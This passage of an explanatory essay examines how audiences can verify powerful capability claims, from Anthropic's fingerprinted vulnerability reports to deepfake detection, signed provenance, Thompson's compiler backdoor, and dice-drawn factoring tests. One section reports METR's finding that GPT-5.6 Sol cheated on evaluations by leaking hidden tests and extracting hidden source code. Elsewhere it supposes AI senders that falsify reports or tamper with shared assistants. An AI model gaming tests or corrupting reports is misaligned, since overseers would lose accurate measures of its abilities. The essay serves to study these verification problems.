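Anthropic tried to fill part of this gap with *cryptographic commitments*. A hash function, like SHA-1, computes a fingerprint from a file. The April post lists fifteen fingerprints of secret reports and attack programs, each 56 letters and digits long. Anthropic promised to publish each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so that anyone could recompute its fingerprint and compare it with the one listed.

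Suppose a sender writes a file that says "The flaw is on line 4,182" and publishes its fingerprint on 1 May. On 1 August the sender publishes the file, and the fingerprints match. If the sender had changed the number to 4,183 in the meantime, the new fingerprint would have looked completely different. To cheat, the sender would have needed to prepare two files with the same fingerprint, which for Anthropic's hash function should take about 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³, attempts. (As explained earlier, such estimates are less reassuring if the sender may be better at breaking codes than anyone else.)

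The file in this example is too easy to guess. If the program has 10,000 lines, an opponent can compute the fingerprint of each of the 10,000 possible sentences and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the file prevents this.

A matching fingerprint proves that the sender had the file by the date outsiders saw the fingerprint. It doesn't prove that an AI system wrote the file, since the sender could have bought the flaw from a human hacker, or that the flaw matters, since line 4,182 might be in a part of the program that nobody uses. Until the sender releases the file, outsiders can't even tell whether it describes a flaw, and Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the files "could be empty". In mid-July the post still displayed all fifteen fingerprints.

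A sender who knows nothing can also publish the fingerprints of 10,000 sealed files, one for each line, wait for somebody else to find the flaw, and then open the matching file. This works like the stock-market swindle, with files instead of letters. The audience can detect it only by counting the files that the sender never opens.

Anthropic has since built a public ledger, which held 7,349 fingerprints on 2 November 2026. In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic promises never to remove a fingerprint, even if it withdraws the finding, so outsiders can do this count. The dates are less useful because they come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the company computed the fingerprint or first listed it. An independently saved copy of the ledger is more reliable evidence of when a file existed.

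### The sceptics' case

Ten days after the announcement, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports, but not how often the model raised false alarms before anyone filtered its output. Schneier and Lie noted that similar AI systems catch nearly every real flaw but also invent plausible ones in correct code.

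Other critics doubted that the capability was new. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* points out that Anthropic had already credited an earlier model, Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 previously unknown flaws. It also cites a test by the security company AISLE, in which eight small, cheap models all found the FreeBSD flaw. A reader replied beneath the article with AISLE's own caveat that it had given its models the faulty code directly, often with a hint. Mythos Preview had to search the whole program, which is much harder.

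*Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing* (Ottenheimer, 2026) made a more detailed case in June. By then Anthropic had reported 23,019 possible flaws but could show fixes for only 75. The faulty FreeBSD code came from the University of Michigan. MIT repaired its own copy in 2007, but FreeBSD then adopted the unrepaired version. Ottenheimer argues that the model may have drawn on the 2007 repair, which was in its training data, instead of discovering the flaw itself. He also notes that several of the firms vouching for the model had invested in Anthropic.

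Comparing 75 with 23,019 is misleading. The 75 were serious flaws, and Anthropic had reported only about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, many too recently to expect a repair. The point about memory is stronger. Carlini and colleagues had written that a previously unknown flaw could not have been in the training data, so finding one must be a genuine discovery. If Ottenheimer is right about the 2007 repair, that test is unsound. But the FreeBSD flaw let an attacker take over real servers, and a system that can recall forgotten repairs is dangerous whether or not that counts as discovery.

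The strongest evidence against Anthropic's claim to be far ahead came from Niels Provos, who wrote the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998. Ottenheimer reports that Provos used cheaper models to reproduce the discovery and to find new flaws. This is more impressive than AISLE's test because the new flaws had no published answer to work from. It suggests that Mythos Preview was less unusual than Anthropic implied, but not that the danger was smaller, because attackers can use cheap models too.

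### Evidence that arrived later

The British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on its own tasks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. Taking full control of a simulated company network required 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

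The tests did not use the flaws Anthropic had kept secret, so they revealed none of them. They showed that the model could carry out a long attack on a weakly protected network once it had access. The network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The model also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems rather than the industrial equipment.

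*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on the first simulation could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would come out at least that far ahead nearly one time in five. Success at Cooling Tower is clearer evidence of improvement, since no model had finished it before.

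The institute's results also partly support critics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated its lead. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that the model did about as well as its rivals on easier, isolated tasks and stood out mainly in long sequences. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also gone well beyond the institute's forecast for the field, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

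Evidence about the withheld flaws arrived more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 97, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 reported and 629 fixed. Maintainers are often unpaid and have little reason to repair flaws that do not exist, so the fixes are good evidence that Mythos Preview and the other Claude models covered by the dashboard found hundreds of real ones. The dashboard also lists the FreeBSD flaw, which the security company VulnCheck had found missing from the ledger in June.

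Disclosures from outside Anthropic also rose. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counts about 1,500 serious flaws that notable organisations published in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the announcement. Some of that increase may come from OpenAI's similar programme or from programmers looking harder, so the count doesn't show how much Mythos Preview contributed.

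Claude's severity ratings have held up less well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers, mostly from six outside firms, checked 1,752 flaws the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6 per cent real but only 62.4 per cent high or critical. The 89 per cent agreement Anthropic reported in April, from 198 cases, looks high by comparison. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings with those of the maintainers, who know their software best. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

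Garrity also found more withdrawn or duplicate entries in the ledger (247) than fixed ones (202), and took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's figure for how many findings are real. That inference is weak, because Anthropic withdraws an entry whenever someone edits the report, which changes its fingerprint. He also complained that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes on the same day that its ledger listed 202, and that is harder to answer.

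Schneier and Lie's question about false alarms is still open. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws by November and judged 94.2 per cent of those real. But Anthropic sends the most serious findings for review first, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. If only half of the rest are real, the overall figure is about 57 per cent. Garrity reports that the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings and confirmed one as a security flaw. Five is too few to generalise from, and curl may have had unusually few flaws left to find. In June, Schneier was still objecting in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that Anthropic's answer amounted to "trust us".

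### Ways to show less than everything

Anthropic showed some of the evidence to **trusted intermediaries** by giving the AI Security Institute access to the model and sending flaws to outside firms. The public didn't need to see the flaws, but had to trust the intermediaries' judgement. An intermediary is more credible if it neither works for whoever is making the claim nor profits from their success. The institute meets that standard better than the firms, which Anthropic pays. Glasswing partners could at first share little of what they found, but Quartz (2026) reports that in May Anthropic allowed them to tell regulators and the public.

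This remedy works only if the sender and the audience are on reasonably good terms. If an AI system threatened a country's power grid and showed a British institute the flaw it would use, the institute would quickly tell the grid's operators. A hostile sender would need an intermediary that could recognise a serious flaw but would keep it secret from the people in danger, and those people would have good reason not to trust it.

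**A sample chosen by the audience** needs less trust. Suppose a sender claims to have 1,000 serious flaws, each described in its own file, and publishes a fingerprint of every file. The audience picks 30 files at random, and the sender must open them. If a tenth of the files were worthless, the audience would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. If half were worthless, the sender would escape detection about one time in a billion. An honest sender gives up only 3 per cent of its flaws.

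The sample has to consist of separate flaws. In November Anthropic lowered some of its totals after finding that many reports were duplicates. Opening one file may also reveal more than one flaw. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* has special rules for patterns that affect many projects, and a sender who revealed one example of such a pattern might lose all the others. Opening a random sample is no use to a sender with a single secret weapon. Anthropic has not tried random selection and instead opens its files as their deadlines pass. Random selection would have answered much sooner the charge that Anthropic was showing only its best results.

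An honest company loses little by delaying disclosure, since the flaws lose their value to attackers once users have installed the repairs. But the evidence can also lose value during the delay. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them, so the company needed a dated fingerprint to show it had known about them before the repairs. A promise to publish the proof in 135 days does almost nothing to convince an audience facing an ultimatum, because a bluffer would make the same promise.

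The remaining option is **a demonstration on a harmless copy**, such as a replica of a power company's network with no power stations attached. The sender could rig a replica it ran itself, but if the audience runs it, the audience can record the attack and learn which flaw to repair. The audience could instead plant new flaws in the replica and ask the system to find them. The sender could not have prepared the answers, and it would show its skill without giving up any flaw it already holds. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, though, and a system that found them might still have no way into the real grid.

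## When recordings, messages and tests cannot be trusted

The tests described so far work only if the audience learns what really happened. Suppose officials design a test that a bluffer has a one-in-a-million chance of passing, and they watch it on a screen in the capital. A bluffer who can change what the screen shows can fake a passing result.

Let *s* be the chance that a bluffer passes the test itself, and *c* the chance that it can falsify the report. If a capable sender always passes, a reported pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/(*s* + *c* − *sc*). With *s* at one in a million and *c* at one in 100, the ratio is about 100. A harder test would barely raise this ratio because it would reduce only *s*, as in the graph test when the sender might see the coin.

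A report usually passes through several systems before it reaches the people who act on it, such as the testing computer, a network, a database and a phone. Suppose there are five such systems, and a bluffer needs to control only one and has an independent 2 per cent chance of controlling each. The chance of controlling at least one, *c*, is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent, and the ratio is about 10.4. A sixth system would lower the ratio to 8.8, below the minimum of 9 required for the deal in the earlier bargaining example. *c* isn't necessarily small when the sender lacks the claimed capability, because a sender that could not win a war might still be able to break into a phone.

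### Judging recordings by eye and ear

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. People judged 53 per cent of images, 57 per cent of videos and 62 per cent of voices correctly, where guessing would give 50. The results varied so much that none of these averages was clearly better than guessing. The 95 per cent interval for video, for example, ran from 48 to 67.

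Newer studies have found similar results. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half real and half from the generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5 per cent of the time. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), the figure for video was 76 per cent, which is unusually high. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately chose difficult pictures, and 165 people averaged 54 per cent.

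In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people played an online game in which they tried to tell real voice recordings from clips made by 138 speech generators. They caught 71.2 per cent of the fakes, almost the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but only 61.3 per cent of those from commercial generators. They recognised 64.1 per cent of the real recordings, down from 72.7 per cent in 2021. The next section considers real recordings that people dismiss as fake.

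An audience can convert such figures into likelihood ratios by dividing the share of real items people call real by the share of fakes they call real. The table lists these ratios for three studies, including one reported in *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), in which 87 people judged 36 clips each.

| Study | Fakes in the test | Real items called real | Fakes called real | Likelihood ratio of the verdict "real" |
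|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Videos made from a still image | 64% | 21% | 3.0 |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Deepfake videos | 79% | 28% | 2.8 |
| Müller and Choong | Voices, all generators | 64% | 29% | 2.2 |
| Müller and Choong | Voices, commercial generators | 64% | 39% | 1.7 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Videos made from a written description | 64% | 57% | 1.1 |

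So one viewer's opinion that a clip looks real should at most triple the odds that it is. Even these ratios may be too high, because the researchers did not choose their fakes the way a sender would. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), nine generators made fakes from the first frames of real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Reviewers spotted 68.6 per cent of the fakes from open-source generators, 52.9 per cent from commercial ones, and only 40.7 per cent from Seedance 2.0. Of the fakes, 633 fooled all five reviewers. A sender could screen its own clips in the same way and release only those that fooled everyone.

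Software did little better on those 633 clips. Google's Gemini scored about 55 per cent, and seven specialised detectors did no better than chance. When Liang and colleagues simulated the effects of sharing a video online, the proportion of fakes that another group of detectors caught fell from 46 to 1.4 per cent. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5 per cent of the time, but they warn that such programs often fail on unfamiliar generators, and a sender may well have a new one.

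Newer fakes can be easier to spot than older ones. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on pictures of faces. Without training, people were right about 57 per cent of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020, and about 89 per cent when they came from Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024. The newer faces were probably easier to spot because they looked too perfect. A video of one to three minutes about a particular generator's flaws, followed by five practice questions, raised accuracy on GPT-5's faces from 82 to 94 per cent, and people still had the skill five months later. General training was less reliable, and lowered accuracy on single pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 88 to 81 per cent. An audience could hardly get specific training for a generator that only the sender has.

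People's confidence in their judgments is a poor guide to whether they are right. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* were as confident about the fake videos as about the real ones, though they made more mistakes on the fakes. The people Xue and colleagues tested predicted their own scores well on average, but overestimated how they ranked against others by about 13 percentile points. An official who accepts that the public can't spot fakes may therefore still expect to do better.

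### Signed records of where a file came from

The audience can ask for proof of where a recording came from instead of looking for flaws in a fake. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for this. A camera that follows the standard attaches a record to each picture. The record contains statements about when and how the camera made the file, along with a fingerprint computed from the file. The camera signs the record with a secret key, and a certificate from an approved authority identifies the signer. Anyone can use software to recompute the fingerprint and check the signature. If somebody has altered the picture without updating the record, the check fails.

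Such a record shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but C2PA (2025) says it doesn't show whether the statements are true. If someone uses a signing camera to photograph a generated image on a good enough screen, the camera will produce a valid record of a photograph it really did take. A signed film of the Mechanical Turk would also be valid, even though a human chess master hidden inside the machine was choosing the moves.

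Signing can fail too. In September 2025 Adam Horshack found that the multiple-exposure feature of Nikon's Z6 III camera could be used to sign a picture the camera had not taken. Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued for the system, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. heise online's *Photo news* reported that some verification websites still accepted the false pictures after that.

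*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that recordings from an ordinary offline camera cannot be authenticated with high confidence. The report, from Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, recommends protecting the signing process in secure camera hardware. It also describes "reversal" attacks, which make fakes look authentic or authentic files look fake. In an example that The Decoder summarises, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a tiny change to a real photograph. The tool correctly signs the result as "AI-modified", and a careless website then labels the whole picture "AI-generated".

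Signed records are most useful when the audience already trusts the signer. A government could send its own officer with a signing camera to a blacked-out town, and the signature would make it much harder for anyone to alter the footage undetected on its way back. But the sender might be able to break the code behind the signature or steal the key. The lack of a signed record means very little, since using the signing standard is voluntary.

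### XPeng cuts open its robot

The audience can also avoid recordings altogether and inspect the thing in person. On 5 November 2025 the Chinese carmaker XPeng unveiled IRON, a humanoid robot that walked so naturally that many people online insisted it was a woman in a costume. City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot* reports that the chief executive, He Xiaopeng, released a video of the robot's insides the next morning. That evening, at a live event, the company switched the robot on and cut open the covering of its leg to show the machinery. The robot then walked off stage, according to newmobility.news' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* (2025). (Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot* places the cutting at the unveiling itself.)

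The cutting was much better evidence than the video, because a company that would hide a woman in a costume could also fake a film of the costume's insides. Even so, Dao Insights reports that some sceptics suggested the robot was a person with a prosthetic leg. That is far-fetched, but the demonstration did have a real weakness, because XPeng chose where to cut. The exhibitors of the Mechanical Turk also chose which doors to open and when. If reporters had picked a spot on the robot's chest, the sceptics would have had much weaker grounds for doubt.

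Cutting the robot open could not rule out a remote operator like Mephisto's, or engineers who had programmed every step in advance. To rule those out, the reporters would have had to block its radio signals and choose a new route for it.

Most people who doubted IRON were not in the room either. They saw the cutting on a screen, so they depended on the reporters who were there.

### A report that nobody else can forge

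An official who stays behind also cannot be sure that an inspector's phone call is genuine, because even recognising a colleague's face and voice is no longer enough to confirm who is calling. Müller and Choong mention a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer.

Code words agreed in person and written on paper work better. Before the inspector leaves, she and the minister draw two random words from a list of 2,000. The first means "the claim passed" and the second "the claim failed", and each of them keeps a handwritten copy. When she phones, she gives the word for her result. An impostor guessing the word for a pass has one chance in 2,000 of being right. Someone who intercepts the call and hears the word for a failure has only slightly better odds, because it rules out just one word.

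This works against any amount of computing power, since there is no code to break. It fails if somebody photographs the sheet or threatens the inspector. The sender could also cut the phone line, so the two of them should agree beforehand that silence doesn't count as a pass. They need new words for each report.

### When a model cheats on its test

In the cases so far, somebody deceives the audience about what happened. A score can also mislead people who watched the whole test, if the system found a way to score well without doing the task as intended.

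In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes this as the time that people would need for the tasks the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

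GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests, where cheating means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, its trial submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Its estimate of the model's capability depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts.

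| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. To see how the scoring of cheating can matter so much, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 40 per cent if those tasks are left out, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Whether the model can do half of the tasks at that length then depends on the scoring rule. Leaving out the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

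The lowest figure, 11.3 hours, could still be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to notice would have counted as success. It could also be too low, because the model may have cheated on some tasks it could have done honestly, simply because cheating was easier. Someone who cares about hacking could also reasonably treat a successful cheat as evidence of skill, though of a different skill from the one being tested.

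METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It judged the model not far beyond its rivals, but based this partly on other scores OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on such information.

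A lower cheating rate next time would be hard to interpret, because the developer might have stopped the cheating or the model might have learned to hide it. METR found the open cheating reassuring in one respect, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far less cheating. A system might also attack the computers that run a test and change the recorded score directly.

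Testers can remove some of these opportunities by giving the system only the text of the task, taking back only an answer, and grading it on a separate machine. This suits a task whose answer fits on a sheet of paper, but is much harder to arrange when the system must work for days on a real computer.

### A flaw that does not appear in the source code

The audience might want to read the separate machine's software before using it, to make sure it is safe. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a lecture by a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explains why reading it isn't enough.

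Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a *compiler* translates it into instructions for the machine. An earlier version of the compiler usually translates the compiler's own source code. Thompson first changed a compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a secret password that let him into any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this change, so he added a second one, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated a compiler.

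He could then translate the altered source code once, install the result, and delete both changes from the source. The source code of the login program and the compiler would look innocent, but the installed compiler would still put the secret password into every new login program and both changes into every new compiler. Thompson adds that somebody could hide the same trick lower down, for example in the instructions built into the hardware, where it would be even harder to find.

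In his 2009 doctoral dissertation, David A. Wheeler described a way to test a suspect compiler using a second one, preferably written by unrelated people. The second compiler translates the suspect compiler's source code into a new compiler. The new compiler's instructions won't match the suspect one's, since different compilers translate differently, but it should behave as the source code describes. The new compiler then translates the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is clean and was built by compiling that source code with itself, the result should match the suspect compiler exactly. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's trick and the second compiler doesn't, the result won't match.

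The second compiler can have many faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. The people who certified the Riemann proof used several independent checkers for a similar reason. Somebody still has to read the first compiler's source code, because a match shows only that the compiler corresponds to it.

Independent checks can also help with the chain of five systems described at the start of this section. Suppose the report travels through two separate chains and the audience accepts it only if the two versions match. A bluffer with a 9.6 per cent chance of controlling each chain has a 0.9 per cent chance of controlling both, so the likelihood ratio rises from about 10 to about 108. This assumes that the break-ins are independent. If the same flaw lets the bluffer into both chains, for instance because they use the same operating system, the second chain adds almost nothing.

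### Experts who use the same AI system

The same problem can affect human experts when they follow each other, as the advisers in the earlier example did. If three experts judge independently and each is right 80 per cent of the time, their joint endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64.

Suppose all three experts use the same AI assistant, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a bluffer has tampered with it well enough to convince them all. They would then endorse a bluff 10.7 per cent of the time instead of 0.8 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 4.8. That is too low for the deal in the bargaining example, even if each expert worked carefully. If the assistant is another copy of the system whose claim they are judging, or another model with similar goals, the chance of tampering could be much higher.

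AI advice can be useful when nobody has tampered with it. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites earlier research in which combining human and AI judgements of deepfakes improved accuracy, though misleading AI output also pushed people towards wrong answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours having people and the AI judge independently, then combining their answers.

An audience could therefore ask experts to write down their verdicts before they consult any AI system, and ask a few not to consult one at all. Experts working without AI will be slower, and there are already results they could not check in the time available. But if their verdicts differ sharply from those of colleagues who used AI, the audience will at least know there is something to investigate.

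### A test with dice, old computers and long division

An audience that distrusts its networks, recordings and AI systems can still run some tests that require it to trust very little. Suppose the sender claims it can factor any 800-digit number within a day. This claim is a good candidate for such a test because both the number and its factors fit on paper.

The witnesses, say five people who already know each other and represent groups with different interests, meet in a room without phones or computers. They write down the rules before they start. They will set three numbers, and the sender must find all the prime factors of each within 24 hours.

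The witnesses draw the numbers with ten-sided dice. For each digit, each of the five witnesses throws a die out of sight of the others. They then add the results and keep the last digit of the total. The digit is random even if four of the dice are loaded, as long as the fifth is fair and nobody can change a throw after seeing the rest. If each witness has ten dice in different colours, they can draw ten digits at a time and finish all 2,400 in 240 rounds. Everyone copies the numbers by hand, and the group compares copies.

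The numbers don't have to be secret, because nobody in the room knows their factors. The witnesses can read the numbers out over a telephone that the sender controls, since altering them on the way would only make the sender more likely to fail. The answer can come back over the same telephone, because the witnesses will check it against the numbers on their own paper.

The first of two checks is that the factors are prime, because a bluffer could divide out a few small factors and pretend that the long number left over was prime. Testing such long numbers by hand is impractical, but a home computer from the 1990s can do it in minutes. The witnesses buy several second-hand, of different makes and all older than the sender, and never connect them to anything. They type in a short program from a printed book, and accept a factor only if the program reports it as prime on every machine. Thompson's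 trick is still possible on old machines, but whoever installed it would have had to anticipate this test decades ago.

The witnesses can check by hand that the factors multiply to the right number, without doing the whole multiplication, by comparing remainders. In the earlier example, 8,633 = 89 × 97, the three numbers leave remainders of 2, 5 and 6 when divided by 7. Multiplying 5 by 6 gives 30, which also leaves 2, so the answer passes. The false answer 89 × 90 would pass too, because 90 also leaves 6. But it fails when the numbers are divided by 11, because 89 and 90 leave 1 and 2, which multiply to 2, while 8,633 leaves 9.

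For the real test, the witnesses use dice to pick four-digit primes to divide by, only after the answer has arrived. A wrong product passes a check only if the prime divides the difference between it and the correct product. That difference has at most 800 digits, so no more than 266 of the 1,061 four-digit primes can divide it, and a wrong answer passes each check with a probability of about a quarter at most. Five checks reduce this to about one in 1,000. They require roughly 24,000 steps of long division for the three numbers, which ten people could finish in under seven hours at ten seconds a step.

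Known methods can completely factor roughly one in ten random 800-digit numbers, those whose prime factors are all fairly short except the largest. A bluffer has about one chance in 1,000 of passing on all three numbers, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that a bluffer has corrupted the witnesses or their machines, the ratio falls to about 90, which is still ten times what the deal in the bargaining example required.

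The witnesses report to the minister in person, or use words they agreed on in advance. A sceptic can repeat the arithmetic from a paper copy, but has to trust that the witnesses really threw dice, since they could have chosen numbers whose factors the sender already knew. The easiest remedy is to invite the sceptic to bring her own die to the next test.

### Which claims this procedure can test

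The same approach works for other claims if the audience can draw the challenge at random and see the result for itself. In a chess match, for example, messengers can carry the moves, and anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate. Predictions also work if witnesses can observe the predicted events. Batteries and other devices that the audience can take away are suitable if the witnesses choose which ones to test.

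Witnesses could partly test even a claim to be able to break into any power grid. They could use dice to pick three empty buildings from a list of 400, stand outside them, and give the sender ten minutes to switch off the lights. A bluffer with accomplices or secret access at 5 per cent of the buildings would succeed at all three about one time in 8,000. Success would show wide access to the electricity supply, but not that the sender could black out the whole country or keep it dark while engineers tried to restore power. A hostile sender might also refuse the test to keep its route into the grid secret.

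The audience could not verify most long proofs that need a computer to check them. Nobody could type the original Riemann proof into an old computer. A modern computer can check the compact version, but then the audience has to trust that computer and its software. The audience could test medical claims with paper records and witnesses at the bedside, but this would take months, which is too long when facing an ultimatum.

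Some claims can't be tested this way, however much time the audience has. Witnesses can confirm that a system did something in front of them, but not that it has no hidden copy elsewhere or that it hasn't already broken into the government's computers. They can't test whether the sender would win a war this way, because they can't run a random sample of wars and count its wins. They also can't learn what the sender intends to do after the audience gives way, no matter how many numbers it factors correctly.

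## The danger of disbelieving a real display

An audience that yields only to claims it has tested will rarely fall for a bluff, but it may defy a sender that can do what it says. Japan's leaders faced such a sender in August 1945. The United States had an atomic bomb, a weapon Japan had tried and failed to build, and American scientists had spent part of that summer arguing about how to reveal it.

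### The demonstration that never took place

In June 1945, seven scientists in Chicago working on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, wrote a secret report for the government. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations (then a name for the Allies), before anyone used one in war.

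Their main aim was an international ban on nuclear weapons. They thought other countries were unlikely to accept one from a nation that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. If Japan rejected an ultimatum after a display, the United States could still use the bomb with Allied approval. They doubted that the first few bombs would break Japan's will, because ordinary bombing would already have burned down most of its major cities. But they also thought any display would start an arms race by proving to other countries that the bomb worked. If a ban was impossible, they argued, the United States should keep those countries unsure for as long as it could.

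A demonstration meant to end the war needed a different audience, Japan's leaders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016) describes how a panel of four physicists advising the government considered such a demonstration, perhaps an explosion over Tokyo Bay at night. One of the four, Ernest Lawrence, had suggested a demonstration at a meeting on 31 May. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, the others at the meeting feared that the bomb might not go off, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value.

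By 16 June Lawrence had joined the rest of the panel in rejecting a demonstration. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote, "We can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war," though they said they had no special competence in political or military questions. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that the committee agreed five days later and recommended using the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by other buildings.

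The objections about prisoners and the plane applied only if Japan controlled the site and knew it in advance. An audience that chooses where a display takes place can also sabotage it. The fear of a dud applied anywhere, and it was reasonable in June, because the first atomic bomb was not tested until 16 July, in New Mexico. The Department of Defense's *The Uncertain Summer of 1945* notes that even after the test, military planners regarded the bomb as a weapon of unknown force and reliability.

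A dud could have done real harm by making a real bomb look like a bluff. Suppose Japanese observers had thought the bomb was equally likely to be real or fake, and that a real bomb had a 10 per cent chance of failing. A fake was certain to fail, so after seeing a dud, the observers should have cut their estimate of the chance that the bomb was real from 50 to 9 per cent.

### The investigation at Hiroshima

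An American plane dropped the first bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August, and President Truman announced that it was atomic. The next morning, a message reached Tokyo that a single bomb had destroyed the whole city instantly. Army leaders still insisted on an investigation before Japan conceded that the Americans had an atomic bomb, according to American Heritage's *What Were the Japanese Thinking?* (2026). At a cabinet meeting that afternoon, the army minister, Korechika Anami, dismissed the American announcement as propaganda, and the cabinet decided to wait for investigators to report (Hasegawa, *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, 2007). Atomic Archive's *What Happened* quotes Japanese sceptics who doubted that anyone could carry so unstable a device across the Pacific and said that "to date American technique is not that highly developed".

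It was sensible to investigate, because the United States had a motive to exaggerate and a ruined city did not by itself prove that an atomic bomb had been used. Fleets of ordinary bombers had ruined dozens of other cities. The investigators needed to find evidence that only an atomic bomb would leave.

The physicist Yoshio Nishina knew what to look for because he had led the Japanese army's attempt to build a bomb. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center reports that his laboratory failed to enrich uranium and that an air raid destroyed the apparatus in April 1945. He ended the project in June. According to the Nuclear Museum, he saw Truman's statement the day after the attack and told the government that the claim was true.

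On 8 August Nishina arrived in Hiroshima with a team of about thirty. Atomic Archive's *Claw Marks* reports that he felt sure the bomb was nuclear as soon as he saw the city from the plane. The team later examined people who had died without visible wounds and found severe internal damage. One of his colleagues drove around the city with an electroscope, an instrument that detects radiation, and his laboratory in Tokyo tested soil samples. Ordinary explosives do not make soil radioactive, so testing the soil was a better way to tell an atomic bomb from a large conventional raid than looking at the extent of the destruction.

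The prime minister's office had Nishina's findings by the evening of 8 August, but a joint army and navy panel did not officially conclude that the bomb was atomic until 10 August, the Hiroshima Peace Media Center reports. By then the second bomb had killed at least 40,000 people in Nagasaki, and Emperor Hirohito had decided in favour of surrender at a conference that began just after midnight.

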